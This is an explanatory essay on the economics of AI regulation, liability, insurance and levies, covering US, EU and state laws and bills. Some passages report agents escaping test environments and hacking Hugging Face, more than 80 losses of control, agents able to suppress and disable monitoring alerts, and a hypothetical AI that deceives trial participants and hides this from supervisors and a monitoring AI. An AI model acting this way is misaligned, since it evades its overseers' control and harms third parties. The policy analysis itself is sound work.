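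A tax meant to redistribute money can be set without estimating each company's harm. When a company replaces workers with AI, it stops paying payroll taxes on their wages, which in the United States fund pensions and health care. Faivre and Cen consider taxing AI services or unusually high profits to replace the lost revenue and pay for retraining. But legislators can spend the money on anything unless the law reserves it for a purpose. A tax that discourages an activity also raises less money from it, so officials setting the rate have to decide whether deterrence or revenue matters more.

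A levy that only pays for oversight can be set at a much lower rate. For 2027, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops tests for AI, asked Congress for $73 million for its AI work. A levy of about 1% on the revenue of fifteen developers earning $500 million each, the level at which California's extra duties begin, could cover that. Fees on tobacco manufacturers already help pay for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. A levy of this size would hardly change what developers do, but it could pay for the competent regulator that two-stage approval depends on.

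## Using liability and insurance

A regulator that approves models in advance must judge them before anyone knows what they will do, whereas a court can wait until harm has happened and the evidence is better. By then, however, the developer may not have enough money to pay for the harm. How much it owes depends on the liability rule the court applies.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

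In the invented hacking test, good sealing costs $1 million and leaves an expected harm to others of $400,000. If a court regards good sealing as reasonable care, both negligence and strict liability give the developer a reason to pay for it, because with loose sealing it would expect to owe $8 million. But if the model escapes from a well-sealed sandbox, the developer owes nothing under negligence and the full $400 million under strict liability.

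The choice between negligence and strict liability affects whether the developer runs the test at all. If the test were worth only $1.2 million, the developer would gain $200,000 after paying for the sealing, so under negligence it would go ahead despite imposing $400,000 of expected harm on others. It would cancel the test under strict liability because it would have to pay for that harm too. Weil compares this with driving. When a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so large. Weil expects courts to judge AI just as narrowly, asking whether a developer did the standard safety work but not whether it should have built the model.

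Strict liability also rewards new precautions. If a developer spent $300,000 to remove the last 0.1% of risk, it would save $400,000 in expected damages under strict liability. Under negligence it would save nothing until courts treated the new method as part of reasonable care. This incentive matters more for AI than for most products, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

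An over-optimistic developer takes too little care even under strict liability. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, concludes that strict liability is nevertheless the best rule when the injurer thinks harm is less likely than the victim does, provided courts award damages greater than the victim's loss.

### Shavell's four conditions

Whether liability or regulation controls a risk better depends on four things, according to the Harvard legal scholar Steven Shavell. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists them as follows:

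- whether firms or officials know more about the risk;
- whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether it would face a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

Developers' knowledge is mostly a reason to prefer liability for AI, because a developer that must pay for harm can act on what it knows without convincing an official. It may still act badly, as OpenAI's staff did when they saw no need to stop the test after the alarm of 27 June. The developer's advantage in knowledge is also smaller for the risk of extinction, since its own experts disagree widely about the probability.

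Regulation has an advantage over liability when the possible harm is more than a developer could pay for. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and plans a release with a 0.2% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, although the precaution would prevent $2 billion in expected harm to others. Its decision would be the same if the possible damage were larger, because $1 trillion would already bankrupt it. Weil gives the example of an accident that kills a million people, for which the damages would be $10 trillion at $10 million a life.

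Victims may also fail to sue. They may not know whose model harmed them, or each may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. For four days, Hugging Face did not know whose model had harmed it, and its chief executive chose not to sue even after finding out. If a developer expects to be sued for only one accident in four, it will consider only a quarter of the harm when making decisions.

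Liability costs less to run than official review when accidents are rare. Suppose a review costs $2 million per release and a lawsuit costs both sides and the court $20 million in total. If one release in a hundred leads to a lawsuit, lawsuits cost an average of $200,000 per release, a tenth as much as reviews. But there are only a few frontier developers, so even thorough reviews of their models would cost little compared with the harm at stake. The saving matters more for the many thousands of firms that build products on those models.

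Shavell thinks societies have broadly been sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) formalises his argument. In the model, regulation falls short because officials know too little about each firm's risk, and liability because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better than using either alone. Liability alone may fail completely for a catastrophe, because there might be no working court to sue in.

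### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can sue when the victims don't. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the suit's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is close to the comparison an economist would make.

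The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted by CBS News, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

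The fines would be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the fines would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it gained through unfair competition. None of these sums depends on what the break-in cost Hugging Face, so they would match the external cost only by chance.

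The court orders could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its systems and secure its testing environments. In effect, a judge would be writing safety rules after the harm, with evidence of what went wrong, but the rules would not bind OpenAI's rivals. Even so, the threat of lawsuits is real, as at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they blame on its chatbots, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

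### Liability in the federal bills

Federal lawmakers have proposed a more direct route to payment. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The break-in fits that description closely, since nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face. As described there, liability would depend on what the model did, so the clause is closer to strict liability than to negligence. It is less clear who would owe what if a criminal deliberately used a model to steal, because the theft would be intended.

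The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, co-sponsor Don Beyer says the three sponsors are still seeking comments on the text.

After Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, the leading state bills dropped that bill's liability provisions and concentrated on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Members of Congress have since revived liability proposals. In October 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

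Two other federal proposals would affect who pays when an AI developer cannot. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes the AI LEAD Act of 2025, under which a company that deploys someone else's AI could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer is solvent and within the court's reach, but would stay in the case if the developer has gone bankrupt. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to a harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A victim could then normally collect the whole sum from whichever of them has money. A deploying company that might have to pay its supplier's damages has a reason to choose a careful supplier, but few companies could pay for a trillion-dollar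 accident.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost, to make AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. Courts would award them when an AI system causes a harm small enough for its developer to pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who sue. The award then has two parts:

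1. Each participant suffered $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages are $10 million.
2. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, with an average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that is $20 million each in punitive damages.

If developers expect such awards, they have a reason to prevent the catastrophe even though they could never pay for it.

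How well this works depends on how often near misses happen. The $2 billion award covers the whole expected harm only if every such deployment ends in a near miss. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for imposing $2 billion of risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to cover the expected harm. In general, the award should equal the harm from a catastrophe divided by the number of near misses per catastrophe.

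| Near misses for each $1 trillion catastrophe | Award needed in each near miss | Share of a $100 billion developer's assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 500 | $2 billion | 2% |
| 50 | $20 billion | 20% |
| 10 | $100 billion | 100% |

Weil accepts that if there were only ten near misses for each catastrophe, the threat of punitive damages would probably be too weak to prevent the most extreme risks, and suggests that AI systems might then need approval before release. No one knows the true ratio. OpenAI's 80 or so incidents show that agents escape control fairly often, but not how many of those escapes could have been disastrous.

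Weil also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small harms might do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer could train a model to stop the crude deceptions that lead to lawsuits without removing its capacity for longer-term deception. Larger awards would also give developers a stronger reason to hide near misses. This could leave regulators uninformed, since California learned of the 80 incidents from OpenAI itself.

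### Objections from supporters of regulation

In Weil's account, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want lawsuits to fill gaps until proper regulation exists, but doubt that lawsuits can deal with very large harms. Weil agrees that they can't under present law and proposes punitive damages as the remedy. But American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to make them many times larger than the ordinary damages. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages would be 200 times larger. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could change these doctrines.

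Estimating the 0.2% is a harder problem. Weil replies that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed, when it knows more than a regulator did beforehand. That is an advantage, but one failure may reveal little about a much larger one. If expert witnesses put the chance at anywhere from 0.02% to 2%, the award could range from $200 million to $20 billion, and developers would have trouble planning for it.

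Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability would slow innovation that benefits other people. Weil thinks the government should subsidise those benefits directly, since excusing developers from damages rewards careless and careful ones alike. He adds that regulators' rules would slow innovation at least as much for the same reduction in risk, because some would be too strict and others too lax. The argument for subsidies is strong where officials can identify the benefits but weaker where nobody records them, as with the small organisations in the earlier example.

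Courts also change the law slowly, so Weil wants legislatures to write the rules in advance, because developers respond to the damages they expect. A developer that misjudges its risk may ignore the threat of a lawsuit, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Each developer would then have to convince an insurer, which is usually more cautious than the developer, that its model is safe.

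### How insurance puts a price on the risk

An insurer charges a premium based on the losses it expects to pay, plus its own costs and profit. For the hacking test with loose sealing, the expected loss is $8 million. If the insurer adds a quarter for costs and profit, the premium is $10 million. Good sealing cuts the expected loss to $400,000 and the premium to $500,000. By spending $1 million on sealing, the developer saves $9.5 million on its premium, and it knows this before it runs the test. A developer that is optimistic about the risk is offered the same saving, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate.

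The insurer has to check the sealing, though. If it charged every developer the same premium, an insured developer would have less reason to take care than an uninsured one.

Many insurers would rather avoid AI than price it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reported in spring 2026 that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard corporate policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately. In January Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most American commercial insurers, had published optional exclusions for generative AI:

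- Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury and for advertising injury, such as defamation or breach of copyright in marketing.
- Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for advertising and personal injury, so claims for physical harm remain insured.

Insurers worry mainly that losses will be correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never face more than 20 claims in a year, so reserves of $200 million are nearly always enough. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model and the losses come from a single fault in it, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer would need fifty times the reserves.

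Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company. That much would cover the accident in the hacking test, but at most a quarter of Weil's $2 billion award and 0.05% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

Insurers also lack a record of past AI losses like the many years of data that let them price fire insurance. As of November 2026, leading AI laboratories had disclosed no incident with damage above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so insurers have to guess at the large losses that worry them most. Even smaller claims are hard to value. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, wants more than $110 million from Google for an AI-generated search summary that invented a lawsuit against it, and says it lost $25 million in sales in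 2024.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and they don't cancel anyone's liability. A large company without cover must pay its own damages, so it has as much reason to be careful as before. A small one may be unable to pay damages, and its victims may get nothing.

Some insurers sell cover for AI risks. In March 2026 HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small and medium-sized businesses, for accidents such as water damage after a chatbot gives bad installation instructions. QBE offers cover for fines under the EU AI Act, on condition that the customer shows it complies with the Act's governance rules. The condition encourages compliance, but the cover weakens the fine's deterrent effect because the insurer pays it.

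None of these products would meet a large compulsory requirement for frontier developers. If the law required $10 billion of cover and insurers would sell only $500 million, a developer would have to set aside the other $9.5 billion itself or not release its model. Weil accepts that this makes compulsory insurance partly a form of advance regulation. To set the requirement, a regulator would still have to estimate the greatest harm each model could do.

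### Copying the nuclear scheme

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when private companies began to build nuclear power stations. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry cover and limits what they owe. By 2024 each site needed about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident cost more than that, all reactor operators would contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together came to roughly $16 billion, which was also the cap on what the industry would have to pay. Victims would bear any loss above the cap unless Congress voted to compensate them.

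Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that the Act might be a good model for AI. It secures money before an accident and includes ways to get it to victims quickly. A shared fund would also give developers a reason to watch their rivals' safety, since they would help pay for one another's accidents.

Weil objects to the cap because it weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, and he thinks it makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. With a $16 billion limit, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would cost the developer at most $32 million in expectation, compared with $200 million if it stood to lose all of its $100 billion. The nuclear industry needs less of that incentive because regulators know how to make power stations safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Weil notes that nuclear power has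 proved much safer than coal or gas, although he thinks that strict regulation combined with capped liability has almost entirely stifled its growth.

The two sides are closer on insurance than on the cap, since Weil also wants compulsory cover. Congress could require insurance and a shared fund for AI without capping developers' liability beyond them. Developers would probably resist, and some might not build without a cap, the concern that led to the nuclear cap. How much a cap would reduce safety depends on whether regulators could enforce effective precautions. If they could, developers would have to take those precautions regardless of their liability. Otherwise, developers would have less reason to look for better precautions, and the public would bear most of the loss when existing ones failed.

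## What AI laws and bills make developers pay for

Courts make developers pay for harm that has already happened, but the AI laws now in force mostly penalise earlier failures, such as not publishing a safety plan or not reporting an accident. These penalties still work somewhat like prices, because a developer can compare the cost of obeying with the cost of getting caught. By Pigou's reasoning, a developer should also pay less when it imposes less risk, which the laws only partly achieve.

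### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the company must also test it (including by trying to provoke bad behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

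Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, 3% is the higher figure, so one with €20 billion could owe €600 million. (The Act's 7% maximum applies to banned uses of AI.)

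Careful developers pay somewhat less. They already do much of the testing, so the duties add little to their costs, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was when it sets a fine. But the Commission fines companies for breaching their duties, so a company that met all of them would owe it nothing even if its model did great damage.

The duty to report depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act includes serious harm to property but doesn't define how much harm is serious. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty's scope is legally uncertain, and favours interpreting it according to its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed.

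The Commission may soon investigate OpenAI and Anthropic under the Act. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, because both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a developer could be fined hundreds of millions of euros for failing to document a chatbot, but could not be fined under the Act for an agent that escapes during an internal test.

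### Published promises in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires each large frontier developer to write and publish its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer looks for dangerous capabilities, decides whether a model is fit to deploy, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. The developer must review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

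Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but they too must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to comply with its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Because the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, developers have a reason to promise little. A developer that promises monthly outside tests risks a penalty for missing one, a risk it could avoid by promising none. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own voluntary safety policy, and doubts that lawmakers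 could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will register developers, issue regulations and charge fees to pay for its work. Those fees are a small levy that even fully compliant developers pay. As in California, victims cannot sue under the law. Illinois will go further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's overview of state laws, *United States*.

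The state penalties are far smaller than the harm the laws are meant to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Fifty deaths, valued at $10 million each, would be a loss of $500 million.

| Law | Highest penalty for one violation | Compared with $1 billion of damage |
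|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.1%, then 0.3% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion | More than half |

Both states had considered larger maximum penalties. An analysis for the California Assembly records that legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

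A penalty for failing to report an accident has to outweigh what the developer gains by staying silent. This holds even if, as supporters of these laws could fairly argue, the penalties are only for missing documents and courts can still charge for the harm itself. Suppose reporting an accident would bring a lawsuit costing $20 million, and officials discover one in four hidden accidents. A developer that hides the accident risks the lawsuit and a $1 million penalty, for an expected cost of $5.25 million (a quarter of $21 million). Reporting costs it the full $20 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to make reporting cheaper.

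SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, which is meant to make problems more likely to be discovered.

SB 53 requires developers to report few incidents. OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because it did not kill or injure anyone. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

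California therefore sued OpenAI under older, more general laws. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice's announcement of the suit, makes the external-cost argument that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

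### Fryer's objection to uniform duties

Roland Fryer, an economist at Harvard, thinks laws like these take the wrong approach. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, he explains that a regulator often cannot see a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that the company knows this and acts strategically. A safe developer and a dangerous one can both file a tidy report. A reader's summary of the article, aritang's *WSJ Opinion*, concludes that current rules impose uniform burdens that generate paperwork and reveal no information.

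Fryer's main evidence comes from hiring. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that lead to discriminatory hiring, and defines AI so broadly that centuries-old statistical methods might count. He says companies he works with have dropped algorithms that chose candidates more on merit than people did, because the legal risk was not worth it. The example shows that a vague rule can lead companies to drop a useful product, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. He doesn't name the companies in the article's opening argument, and a company deciding whether to use a hiring tool is in a different position from one whose whole business is AI.

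The alternative is to offer companies a choice that reveals how risky they are. In the summary's version, a company can either open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability, with penalties that match the harm to society. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and exempts the company from strict liability, and a dangerous developer that chooses it has a 90% chance of being discovered and fined $100 million.

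| Yearly cost to the developer | Accept the audit | Accept strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer, with $5m of expected harm to others | $2m | $5m |
| Dangerous developer, with $50m of expected harm | $92m | $50m |

Each developer picks the option that is cheaper for it, so safe developers accept inspection and dangerous ones pay for the harm they do. The regulator can tell from these choices which developers are safe.

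The choice depends on how often the auditor catches dangerous developers, though. If it caught fewer than 48% of them, accepting the audit would cost them less than $50 million and they would pose as safe. This is a real worry for AI because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. The liability option has the usual weakness that no developer could pay for a catastrophe. According to the summary, some companies, such as start-ups still learning about their own systems, also don't know how risky they are, and a developer that believes its dangerous model is safe would choose the audit.

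### What disclosure is good for

Defenders of disclosure see it as a foundation for other instruments. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that timely reports would let the government respond as dangerous capabilities emerge, and that smaller companies' models might require further legislation. They noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported enough. The law adds little cost for a developer that already published a good framework.

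Published information also helps in court. A judge can compare a developer's published framework with what the developer did, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites two of the company's own publications, Associated Press reported. One is an October report that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

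Developers that supply such evidence take on a legal risk that their secretive rivals avoid, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory. But SB 53 helps victims less than it helps the state, because it exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act. A company in Hugging Face's position could not obtain them through a public records request.

Fryer's criticism is therefore strongest where disclosure ends once a document is filed, and weaker where officials read the reports, check them against other evidence and can act on what they find.

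### New York City's missing audits

New York City has made disclosure compulsory but done little to check compliance. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly audit for bias by race and sex, publish a summary and notify candidates. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

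In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. Someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply or is breaking it, a problem the study calls null compliance.

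City officials were no better at telling these cases apart. In 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that they had found one breach among the 32 companies they reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

The penalties would be large enough to deter violations if the city imposed them. At $1,500 a day, a year of unlawful use would cost nearly $550,000. But if the chance of paying is 1%, the expected penalty is about $5,500, so an employer saves money by skipping a $20,000 audit. An audit that found bias might also help a rejected candidate sue, which gives employers another reason to skip it.

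Frontier developers are easier to watch than the city's employers because there are few of them and all are well known. But SB 53 has a similar weakness, because the developer makes the initial judgment about whether an accident is serious enough to report.

### The bills before Congress

The main proposals in Congress would burden developers chiefly through delay. Hashim and colleagues compared three of them as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

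| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Who would test its models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Meet government standards before using a model internally or releasing it | Government evaluators inside the company |

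The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, tied audits to a company's revenue and resources. It also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that disobeyed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A careful company would therefore face the same audits as a careless one of the same size, though the careless one would be more likely to fail them.

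The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, nor would any other duty tied to release. The SAFE AI Act might have covered it, because it also requires tests before internal use, but only if running a model in a hacking test counts as internal use.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, without the 18-month wait that applies to most of the draft. Any of the bills would need to get past President Trump, who in September called the idea that AI will destroy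 the world a "hoax".

The administration can already impose similar costs without a new law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The suspension was costly for Anthropic, but a developer that doesn't know in advance what will trigger a suspension cannot avoid it by taking more care. With a published standard, developers would at least know which precautions would spare them the delay.

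### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive proposed his own outline for a law on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause but wants AI development to slow down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
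- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
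- Regulators could block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period could cost far more than a state penalty. If each day of delay cost a developer $5 million, 60 days would cost $300 million and 90 days $450 million. Every developer would face the initial wait, however careful it was, though a qualified agency could extend the wait for models it found worrying. Safety work would be exempt, so researchers could use a new model immediately to study its flaws.

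A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "much more capable" than the one before. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

The fifth principle would reward care more directly by letting a developer carry on as long as its safeguards kept up with its models. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, but proposes no levels and leaves a qualified agency to set them. The agency would need to measure safety as well as capability. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think nobody can yet do this reliably and fear that dangerous development would continue with official approval.

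Amodei wants companies that comply with these rules to remain open to lawsuits, and would let states go further than the federal law. He would hold companies liable for failing to take reasonable care, a milder standard than the strict liability that Weil favours.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January and plans to try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days. The shorter wait is easy to explain, since a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals, but it means that nobody has yet tested what a 60-day wait would cost.

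Some critics think the plan is too weak, while others doubt its sincerity. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods would still let AI progress speed up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, liked many of the proposals but pointed to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and letting Anthropic say publicly whether it supports that bill.

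## Counting the cost of compliance

To judge whether a rule costs more than the harm it prevents, a government has to estimate the compliance cost before it acts. This is what a firm spends or loses by obeying the rule, beyond what it would have spent or lost anyway. Amodei's waiting period could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, while SB 53's paperwork may cost little more than staff time. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* adds that working through the costs can expose assumptions and inconsistencies in a rule that its drafters overlooked.

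### How to count

The count takes five steps:

1. List every task the rule requires, and price the staff time, outside services and equipment.
2. Subtract what the firm already does.
3. Separate one-off costs from yearly ones, and fixed costs from those that grow with the number of products.
4. Add the profit lost to delay.
5. Add the regulator's own budget, without counting twice any fees that firms pay towards it.

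Suppose a new law requires a developer that releases four models a year to publish a safety framework and have outsiders test each new model before release.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Writing the framework ($3m once, spread over five years) | $0.6m |
| Keeping the framework up to date | $2m |
| Outside tests, at $1m a model | $4m |
| Less testing and paperwork the developer already did | −$2.6m |
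| Ten days' delay for each model, at $200,000 of lost profit a day | $8m |
| One-tenth of a regulator's $20m budget | $2m |
| Total | $14m |

Delay is the largest item here and the hardest to estimate. The developer may lose almost nothing if a customer buys ten days late, but may lose years of business if the customer goes to a rival. The table excludes fines because a firm that obeys the rule doesn't pay them.

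A regulator's budget depends on its job. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Commission, compares several EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines before they go on sale, had 869 employees and a budget of €358 million in 2020, about 86% of it from fees. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports policy and prepares certification schemes, had a budget of about €17 million in 2019.

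A fixed compliance cost takes up a much larger share of revenue at a small firm than at a large one. If a rule costs every firm $400,000 a year, a firm with $5 million in revenue pays 8% of it, while a firm with $50 billion pays 0.0008%. If the rule also costs $50,000 per product, and the small firm sells one product and the large firm 200, they pay $450,000 and $10.4 million, or 9% and 0.02% of revenue. Such a gap can discourage small firms from entering a market. California and New York narrow it with their $500 million revenue threshold.

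### Where the 17% and the €400,000 come from

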